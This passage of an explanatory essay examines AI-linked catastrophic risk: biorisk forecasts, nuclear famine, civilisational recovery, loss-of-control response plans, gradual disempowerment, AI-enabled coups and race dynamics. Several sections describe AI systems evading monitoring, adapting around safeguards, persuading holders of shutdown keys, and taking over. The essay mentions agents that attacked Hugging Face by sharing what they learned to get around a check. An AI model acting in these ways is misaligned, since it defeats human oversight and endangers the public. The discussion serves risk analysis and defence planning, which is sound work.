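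The trial is good evidence that access to a chatbot in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much less informative about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills the beginners lacked and might use AI to get past a problem they could not solve themselves. Results from tests of knowledge are also more worrying. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

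The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict rare events, surveyed specialists for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on laboratory questions. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute found that a model had probably reached it already. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

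An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be 8,000 times smaller than the threshold for a global catastrophe. The forecast is mostly about bounded harm, and more frequent small epidemics do not imply that a civilisation-ending one is close. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that calls AI-enabled biological weapons "potentially catastrophic yet manageable". The report sets out nine ways to reduce the risk, and its judgement that the weapons are manageable depends on governments, scientists, health services and technology companies putting suitable safeguards in place.

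### Famine after a nuclear war

If an AI incident led to a nuclear war, most of the deaths would probably come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests even in countries that were not bombed. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Xia and co-authors, who estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

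Xia's team combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to calculate how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year. In the US-Russian case, the fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The model used the world population of 2010, so 5 billion deaths would have left around a billion people. The estimate depends heavily on the amount of soot. With 5 million tonnes, the mildest case the team considered, about 250 million people would have starved.

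Scientists disagree about how much soot to expect. Reisner and co-authors at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires after a regional war and found that much less soot would reach the heights where rain cannot wash it out. Researchers who had earlier predicted severe cooling replied that the simulation covered an area with too little to burn and stopped too early. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, and evidence from forest fires is only partly relevant because cities burn differently.

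Xia's headline figures also depend on assumptions about food. They assume that international trade stops and that farmers make few adaptations, such as switching to crops that tolerate cold. Both assumptions raise the death toll. But the calculation also assumes that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible. This lowers the toll, because hoarding, looting and broken railways would make the famine worse.

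Humanity could avoid extinction with far fewer than a billion survivors. Even if the most alarming of these estimates is right, the species would probably survive the global catastrophe, though it is less certain what the survivors could rebuild.

### How many people are enough

In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez considered whether the survivors of catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people would die out within about a generation.

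She thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely after the first catastrophe, which leaves buildings and the climate intact, and very unlikely after the second, in which 800 million people face ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter. Even after the third, with 800,000 survivors, she thinks it is fairly unlikely. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

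One reason is that survivors would have the food left behind by the dead. Rodriguez expects them to live on existing stocks for at least a year, and probably much longer if there are few of them, while they learn to farm, fish or hunt. Some would have little to learn, since 1 to 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers, but the others would find it hard. Rodriguez describes how fit and well-equipped European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic and Australia where local people lived well, because the explorers did not know how to find and prepare the food around them.

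Survivors would also have to find one another. A group of 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes could have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez calculated that if 800,000 people were spread evenly in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would bring them together sooner, unless they avoided strangers for fear of disease.

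Her strongest argument is that scattered groups would face different dangers. For example, a drought that killed everyone in one valley would not affect people on another continent. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000.

Rodriguez points out that this calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. If there is also a 10% chance that a single cause kills every group, the overall chance of extinction is at least 10%, about 300 times as high as before, and dividing the survivors into more groups would not help. Natural disasters rarely cause such correlated failures, which is why she finds independence a reasonable assumption for them.

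Rodriguez describes her work as a first step. She says she spent about an hour on whether the groups in the third case would be large enough, and another hour on whether natural disasters would kill them all. That is very little time for such an important question, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she may have spent more time on it than anyone else. She also left out second catastrophes and long stagnation, so her estimates cover only part of what recovery requires.

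### Whether survivors could rebuild industry

A few thousand farmers could keep the species going without making a vaccine or a tractor again. In *The Precipice*, Ord is optimistic that they would rebuild civilisation, noting that isolated peoples built civilisations independently at least seven times. He also thinks rebuilding might be easier than building was, because survivors would inherit domesticated plants and animals and could reforge iron from old railings instead of smelting ore.

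The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future*, which A Happier World summarised in a video. If 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have libraries, machines they could take apart, and probably some engineers and chemists. MacAskill's main worry is that much of the coal near the surface, which the first industrial societies relied on, has gone. A new industrial society would find it hard to start with solar panels instead, because making them requires existing industry. He still expects industry to return, though it might take centuries.

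Surviving knowledge would be useful only if someone could apply it. Using a chemistry textbook, for example, requires pure chemicals, glassware and reliable heat. What the survivors physically inherited would also last longer than the skills needed to use it. If they spent three generations growing food, nobody alive would have seen a factory running, and digital records would probably be unreadable.

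Civilisation might have to recover more than once, so a high chance of recovering from one collapse does not guarantee a long future. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats recovery as a path through several stages, any of which could end in another collapse. To take an invented example, if humanity had a 90% chance of rebuilding after each collapse, it would have a 59% chance of getting through five. The odds might also get worse each time, because later societies could run out of technical information left by earlier ones, a possibility raised in the discussion under *Fruit picking as an existential risk*. If the chance in the same example fell from 90% to 80%, 70%, 60% and then 50%, humanity would have only about a 15% chance of recovering all five times.

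In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield thinks it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or that civilisation would never recover from one, though he does not rule out either. He thinks a more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the world the survivors built. The survivors could restore the power stations and still live under a lasting tyranny, imposed by people or by AI.

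### When the cause is still there

People have recovered from disasters that killed many of them. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population returned to its earlier level within about two centuries. In Hiroshima, where about 140,000 people died in 1945, limited train service was running within days, and the population returned to its former size within a decade.

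Hiroshima recovered so quickly because the bomb was a single event. The rest of Japan could send help, the war ended within days, and nobody attacked the city again. The plague did return for centuries, but it could not study how people were protecting themselves or search for the villages it had missed by chance.

The Americas after 1492 are a less comforting precedent. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population. Societies that might have recovered from disease alone also faced colonists who stayed, took the land and deliberately exploited the survivors' weakness. Indigenous peoples survived, and many of their communities are growing again, but the Aztec and Inca states never returned.

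Even that catastrophe was confined to part of the world. According to A Happier World, no known collapse has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so nobody has seen what happens to a modern civilisation after it loses half or nine tenths of its people everywhere at once.

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* discusses the possibility that a certain kind of complexity makes a society fragile, and that this fragility is itself a source of catastrophic risk. If so, modern civilisation may collapse more easily than medieval Europe would have, even though it is much richer.

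Statistics of past wars have the same weakness. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits curves to the death tolls of past conflicts and extends them to the death of everyone. The estimates range from an astronomically small annual probability to about 5%, depending on the curve. The paper dismisses the high figure and favours the curves fitted to the deadliest conflicts, which give the tiny ones. But all the data come from wars between humans who hoped to live in the world afterwards, so they contain no information about an opponent that does not need people.

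Unlike past disasters, an AI system could persist after the first wave of deaths, change its methods when people found a defence, and act on every continent at once. Rodriguez's scattered groups would then no longer have independent chances of survival, because the same opponent could look for all of them.

This argument has a limit, because a collapse severe enough to leave people in scattered bands would probably also cut off the electricity and repairs that AI needs. With the technology of 2026, the survivors would most likely outlast the machines. An AI system that could run its own power stations and factories would be more dangerous, because a collapse would weaken people without weakening it. Past recoveries are therefore reasonable evidence about a disaster that AI starts but cannot continue, and poor evidence if it can continue the disaster indefinitely.

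### What forecasters expect

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to debate and forecast various dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They gave separate forecasts for catastrophe, defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The table shows each group's median forecasts by 2100, and the experts in each row specialise in that danger. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives the share of catastrophes that each group implicitly expected to end in extinction.

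| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were much closer on what would follow one. Both expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors, and both thought an AI catastrophe far more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. This difference from nuclear catastrophe fits the idea that AI could keep acting after the first disaster, though the forecasters may have had other reasons.

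The shares also put a rough ceiling on *Q*, the chance that a global catastrophe does not become an existential one. If 18% of AI catastrophes end in extinction, *Q* can be at most 82%, and the experts' figures imply at most 75%. *Q* would be lower if some of the survivors never rebuilt or never regained control. These ceilings are approximate because dividing one median by another does not give the median person's own ratio, and because extinction could come slowly, without a tenth of humanity dying in any five-year period.

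Newer surveys are harder to use for this purpose. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and co-authors, published in 2024. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. The survey combined extinction with permanent disempowerment and had no separate question about a catastrophe that people survive, so its results don't indicate what share of disasters respondents thought would be recoverable.

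The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. After weeks of discussion, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such outcomes.

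The tournament's forecasters have so far underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This suggests that both groups may have expected dangerous capabilities too late, which would make their figures for catastrophe by 2100 too low. It has less bearing on the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and the long-term risk they expected, so the results so far do not show which group to trust.

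## Could people lose control of AI for good?

An AI system could end human control over the future without killing most people. It might suddenly break free and be impossible to stop, or people might come to rely on AI in so many areas that they could no longer manage without it. Either loss would be permanent only if something kept people from taking control back.

### Malfunctions and opponents

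Gruetzemacher's framework for AI emergencies is mainly about sudden loss. If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan is useless and all the protective work has to happen beforehand. If regaining control would be possible but extremely costly, Gruetzemacher thinks the right response depends on whether the loss is *accidental* or *adversarial*. In an accidental loss, no AI system is working against people. For example, trading programs might react to one another so quickly that they drain a market before anyone can step in. In an adversarial loss, an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

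For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges or shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. Engineers set them up in advance, they trigger automatically, and operators can reset them quickly. They work because these accidents end once the systems stop interacting.

He recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures against an opponent, an idea he borrows from nuclear strategy. The lowest rung affects at most one data centre. The next restricts networks, cloud computing and robots more widely, and the highest shuts down power and production. Each higher rung needs approval from more senior officials, who keep the measures in place until they verify that the danger is over.

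The work begins with *containment*, which cuts the AI system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. *Neutralisation* then removes the threat while the system is still contained, and *recovery* restores ordinary services. If the authorities turned everything back on before neutralising the threat, the threat could return at nearly its former strength. After an accident, neutralisation may only require switching off whatever made the systems act together. With an opponent, it may be hard to tell whether neutralisation is complete. Gruetzemacher says replacing the network and computing equipment would give people nearly complete confidence, but he doubts they would do it unless the damage was already close to existential.

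Each safeguard also protects less against an opponent that adapts. Suppose a building has ten exits and somebody locks nine of them. A cleaning robot that picks an exit at random will get out about one time in ten, but a burglar who tries every handle will always get out. A safeguard's past success is less reassuring too. A circuit breaker that has stopped the same fault a hundred times will probably stop it again, but an opponent that has been stopped a hundred times may have learned from those attempts.

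The agents that attacked Hugging Face were adaptive in this sense, because they shared what they learned and looked for ways around a check they expected. Nobody has shown that they were trying to escape OpenAI's control for good.

### Noticing in time

Any response depends on somebody recognising the emergency and having the authority to act. A powerful AI system has no single off switch because it runs on many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule should prevent some delays like last summer's, but not mistakes of judgement. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert but saw no need to stop the test.

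Some behaviour may never set off an alert. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, but half were never caught.

Outside the companies, there is even less to go on. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers had not agreed on which warning signs mattered. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. The report recommends agreed criteria, regular exercises and protection for whistleblowers, and suggests that governments consider making incident reports compulsory.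 It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. This is a serious gap because the top of his ladder requires officials to be extremely confident that the threat is real, and he concedes they may not become that confident quickly.

### Three global last resorts

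Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, also examined three ways to respond if containment came too late. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He chose responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly without other countries' help.

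The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The pulse's effect on computers is highly uncertain. Ordinary buildings weaken it, large data centres may be especially well shielded, and only an actual detonation could settle the question. As a rough illustration, Vermeer calculates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. The pulse might do more damage to power grids, but people also depend on those. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of an attack and retaliate.

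Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI system to spread and coordinate. But the internet has few central points of failure, and many of the companies that run it are outside the United States. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. A partial shutdown might slow a capable system without stopping it, and would disrupt banking, public safety and the control of infrastructure. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

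The remaining option is specialised AI. One kind would compete with the rogue system for computing power, and another would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage to infrastructure. It could also run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. But these tools are still speculative, and to beat an unconstrained opponent they might need so much independence that people lost control of them too.

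Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. Gruetzemacher largely agrees, but he peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

The conclusion is also narrow, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and anything that required lengthy coordination with other governments. His pessimistic findings therefore apply to a system that has already spread worldwide, and have little bearing on one that has just escaped and still depends on a few known facilities. Gruetzemacher expects that early stage to be short.

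### When the response does more damage than the incident

A long shutdown of power or networks could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher suggests that the authorities should use such a shutdown only when the damage from the incident is of roughly the same order as the damage from the shutdown.

That rule leaves out the chance that the measure won't work or that the threat isn't real. Suppose officials fear that an AI system will kill a billion people. A shutdown would kill 100 million people and have a one in five chance of stopping the system. If the threat is certain, the shutdown would save 200 million lives on average and kill 100 million people, so it is worth doing. If officials think the threat has a 50% chance of being real, the shutdown would be expected to save 100 million lives, the same number it would take. At any lower probability, it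 would be expected to kill more people than it saved.

If food stocks and spare medical supplies reduced the shutdown's death toll to 10 million, officials could justify ordering it even if they thought the threat was just 5% likely to be real. This is why Gruetzemacher wants societies to prepare for the harm done by their own emergency measures. Leaders who know that a shutdown is survivable are more likely to order one in time. He says researchers have worked out ways to feed people after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their findings.

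The calculation includes only deaths. If the alternative were a permanent loss of control, more would be at stake, and officials might reasonably act on weaker evidence. But if any suspicion of permanent loss were enough to justify shutting down the power supply, a false alarm could cause a catastrophe.

### Can resilience make the impossible merely costly?

Gruetzemacher also wants to use resilience measures to preserve people's means of regaining control. He suggests that robots' hardware should stop them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. Large power systems would have a physical off switch that nobody could override through a computer, and restarting them would take two people. These measures might make an otherwise irrecoverable incident recoverable, though still extremely damaging.

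The argument for such measures is that even a very intelligent system has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* For example, being more intelligent would not help a computer guess an encryption key any faster. If the key had 256 bits, a common length today, a computer that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need more than 10<sup>45</sup> years to try them all.

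It might help in other ways, though, such as finding a mistake in the encryption software or persuading someone who holds the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim to rule this out. According to Gruetzemacher, they aim to close off the dependable methods of attack, so that an AI system has to rely on ones with a significant chance of failure or detection. Requiring several people to agree before anyone removed a safeguard would make persuasion much less dependable. But this would help far less if those people had the same training, sources and superiors, because one argument might convince them all.

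The main objection is that protecting one lock is far easier than protecting a whole society. An attacker could also threaten people through the water supply, chemical plants, vehicles, hospitals or weapons, and might need to kill only some of them to frighten the rest into obeying. People have already defeated some standard safeguards. For example, before 2010 the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet. Replacing equipment everywhere would take years, while AI might improve in months. Gruetzemacher himself does not know which organisation could manage such a large project, and he accepts that many measures would have limited effect unless other countries adopted them too.

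Vermeer and Heitzenrater's supporters could reply that regaining control requires only that people keep the ability to cut off the few things an AI system cannot do without, above all electricity and computing. This is a much smaller project than protecting everything, and it seems worth doing even if it would not stop the most capable system imaginable. But cutting off electricity and computing is useful only while people can survive the loss. As hospitals, farms and water companies come to rely on the same data centres as AI systems, shutting those centres down will do more harm. The project therefore also depends on keeping essential services able to run without AI.

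Gruetzemacher adds that resilience could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because the attempt would be less likely to succeed. This is the weakest part of his case because it depends on the system weighing the risks and preferring to wait. He acknowledges that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take significant risks.

The computer scientist David Krueger (2026) thinks that resilience is the wrong priority. He expects AI to surpass people in all areas in about five years unless something changes. He thinks human extinction is not certain but could be more likely than not. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems because he thinks other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Even if he is right, a ban might take years to negotiate or might fail, and a physical off switch would be useful in the meantime.

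### How people could lose control without a fight

Gruetzemacher classes the slow loss of control as accidental, but circuit breakers would offer little protection against it. They trip only at a set threshold, and a small step such as a ministry letting AI draft one more kind of regulation would not trigger them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger also co-wrote, is the best-known account of this danger. It argues that humanity could lose control permanently even if no AI system ever sought power. On its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The less obvious reason is that these institutions need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government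 that ruins its citizens loses the taxpayers, officials and soldiers it depends on.

If AI did most of the work, institutions would need people much less, and people would have less power to steer those institutions. Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on human managers could lose business to one that didn't, and a state that relied on human soldiers might fear a rival that had automated its army. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so training systems to follow instructions would not solve the problem.

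Some remedies would only move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which get their income from sources such as oil and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

Norway complicates the comparison, because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such income. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and there is no example yet of a government that needs none of these.

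Shares in AI companies might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who were enormously wealthy at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of the aristocrats remained comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of comfortable loss of influence *relative disempowerment*. They contrast it with *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to afford food, energy or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Either could be an existential catastrophe if it was permanent, although only absolute disempowerment would look like a disaster to the people living through it.

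The loss of control would become permanent when people could no longer hinder the system by refusing to cooperate. Governments and ideologies have done terrible harm in the past, but they all needed people to keep them going. That dependence gave people some influence and meant that systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI systems that didn't need people would not be limited in this way. They would also have to be able to maintain themselves, or a breakdown could give people another chance to regain control.

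Kulveit and colleagues present this as an argument about incentives and do not estimate how likely it is. They quote a much bolder judgement from the researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI after human-level systems arrive and die out as a result. His figure is a personal estimate that cannot be checked against any past case.

### Damage that builds up

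The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route. She distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which a sudden event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. In her "perfect storm" scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights wear down institutions and trust. A shock that society could once have absorbed then causes an irreversible collapse.

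Suppose a country can absorb a shock of up to 20 units of damage. Each year, ordinary problems use up 8 units of this reserve and repairs restore 8. AI adds 1 unit of damage a year that nobody repairs. No single year looks alarming, but after six years the reserve is down to 14, and the country can no longer survive a shock of 15, as it could have at the start.

Until the shock comes, the country can still rebuild its reserve by repairing more than 9 units a year. The shock makes the loss permanent only if it also destroys the means of rebuilding, which would have to be argued separately. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does not depend on a collapse. In the formula for existential risk introduced earlier, it falls under *s*, the chance of an existential catastrophe without a global catastrophe first. Kasirzadeh's scenario belongs in the catastrophe term if the collapse kills a tenth of humanity,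 and under *s* if it doesn't.

### Could a small group seize power and keep it?

AI could also help a few people take control from everyone else. A would-be dictator today needs thousands of others to arrest opponents, run ministries and keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days. A group with enough AI systems to run its weapons, surveillance and administration would need far fewer human accomplices.

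Keeping power might also become easier. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, and that rulers have to fear coups and uprisings. AI could help a ruler spot unrest and suppress it before it spread. Such a group's rule would become permanent once it no longer needed the cooperation of anyone who could refuse, and no outside power could overthrow it.

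Every past regime that looked permanent has eventually fallen or changed. This is evidence against a permanent loss of control to AI, but it comes from regimes that depended on people. The table compares some of the ways those regimes fell with what AI might change.

| What ended the regime or coup | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Troops refused orders | Moscow coup, 1991 | Automated forces might obey every order |
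| Workers went on strike | Iran, 1978–79 | AI could do the strikers' work |
| The ruler died and successors changed course | Spain after Franco, 1975 | AI might keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions |
| A foreign army invaded | Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1979 | Little, unless one group ruled everywhere or was far stronger than its rivals |

The last row bears on rivalry between states. Rivalry may push governments to automate their armies and ministries sooner, but a world with several independent powers is also harder for any one group to rule forever. A dictatorship in one country could be dreadful for the people there and still leave humanity able to recover.

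AI-supported rulers would have weaknesses. They would rely on engineers to maintain the systems and on a supply of chips, and might control neither. They would also have to trust the systems themselves. If the systems did not reliably obey, the rulers might lose power to their own AI, which would not help anyone else. Rule of this kind would be most durable if the systems were obedient, could maintain themselves, and were under a single command that nobody else could change, but no government has anything like this today.

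### Can people still turn back?

Dependence on a technology is reversible as long as the old skills and alternatives survive. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars, but it resumed the lessons in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks on satellite navigation. This was easy because instructors and textbooks were still available. The Netherlands returned to paper ballots in 2008 after campaigners showed that its voting machines were insecure. A government that had relied on AI for thirty years to run its tax office or hospitals might find that the people who knew how to run them without it had retired.

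Opposition could also stop the process long before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, disagree about it, organise and fight back, so their societies are unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

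Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies and states that hold out to fall behind those that don't. They also expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Whether Roland's image fits therefore depends on competition. A country can decline to go through the door, but it may feel forced to follow if its rivals go through and become much stronger.

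Jedlička's objection seems strong for the early stages, when people still have votes, jobs and money. Some are already using them, as the bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence shows. The objection is much weaker for the late stages, when people may still protest but can no longer make anyone listen. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore best read as a warning that people may be losing their chance to act. It does not show that they will lose it, or when.

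Resistance might be violent. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from conflict over AI that people expect but that does not yet exist. If so, opposition might make a quiet, permanent loss of control less likely but violent conflict more likely. In the formula, *s* would fall and *p* would rise.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, but that also depends on choices not yet made about which powers to hand over and when. Each choice can be reasonable in isolation. For example, a hospital that adopts a more accurate diagnostic system has no reason to consider whether the country will still have enough doctors who can work without one.

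### Signs that reversal is becoming harder

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. In the economy, they would track the share of output produced by AI, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do. In culture, they would measure how much of what people read and watch comes from AI.

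Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI, not whether they could stop. A hospital that used AI for 90% of its diagnoses might be able to manage without it tomorrow, because its doctors still practise diagnosing patients themselves. But an army might be unable to stop using AI even if it used it for only 5% of its decisions, if those decisions determined who controlled its weapons.

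More direct signs would include:

- **Time to switch back.** A water company could run without AI for a weekend each year and record what failed. If the list grew longer every year, reversal would be getting harder even if the service kept improving.
- **People who still know how.** The number of trainees matters more than the number of experts, because experts retire. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems about to replace, so training could decline years before the jobs disappear.
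- **Successful refusals.** Courts, legislatures and regulators sometimes order a company or ministry to stop using a system. It would be a bad sign if such orders became rare or if organisations ignored them because they could no longer comply.
- **Who can say no.** If a government could put down a protest without asking any police officer or soldier to take part, one of the oldest limits on its power would have gone.

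When a government loses an election and leaves office, that is good evidence that people can still remove their rulers, but weaker evidence that they can still change how they are governed. The new government may inherit the same AI systems and suppliers, and have too few trained staff to replace the systems. A better test is whether it can switch off a system it promised voters it would remove and still keep the service running.

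## Does rivalry between great powers make AI developers and governments less careful?

Developing and adopting AI more slowly would leave more time to deal with most of the dangers described so far. But a company or government that slows down risks being overtaken by one that doesn't, which gives companies and governments a reason to be less careful. In 2026, Anthropic cited competition, mainly with other companies, when it weakened a safety commitment. It is less clear how much rivalry between states adds to this pressure.

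### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

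A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. How it values a rival's success depends on *enmity*, which runs from 0 to 1. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when enmity is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 1. Neither team knows how capable either of them is, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the AI will be to build. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to that team and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. It also loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, because it adds a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team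 reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, at a safety level of 0.5.

Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, because they made the same cuts, but there is now a 50% chance of disaster. With complete safety, each team could have expected a payoff of 0.5, and now it can expect only 0.25. Yet neither team would gain by becoming more careful alone. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. When teams know nobody's capability, the equilibrium is:

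**safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)**

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, their equations give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
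| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, risk rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams, although the percentages are not forecasts. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

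Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous because the leader can see how close its nearest rival is. When everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over its nearest rival divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1.

This result applies only to knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't count against all openness between rivals. If rivals could see how careful the others were being, they could agree on a higher safety level and check that everyone kept to it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, joint projects and building trust as ways out of the equilibrium.

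### What the loser keeps and who gets hurt

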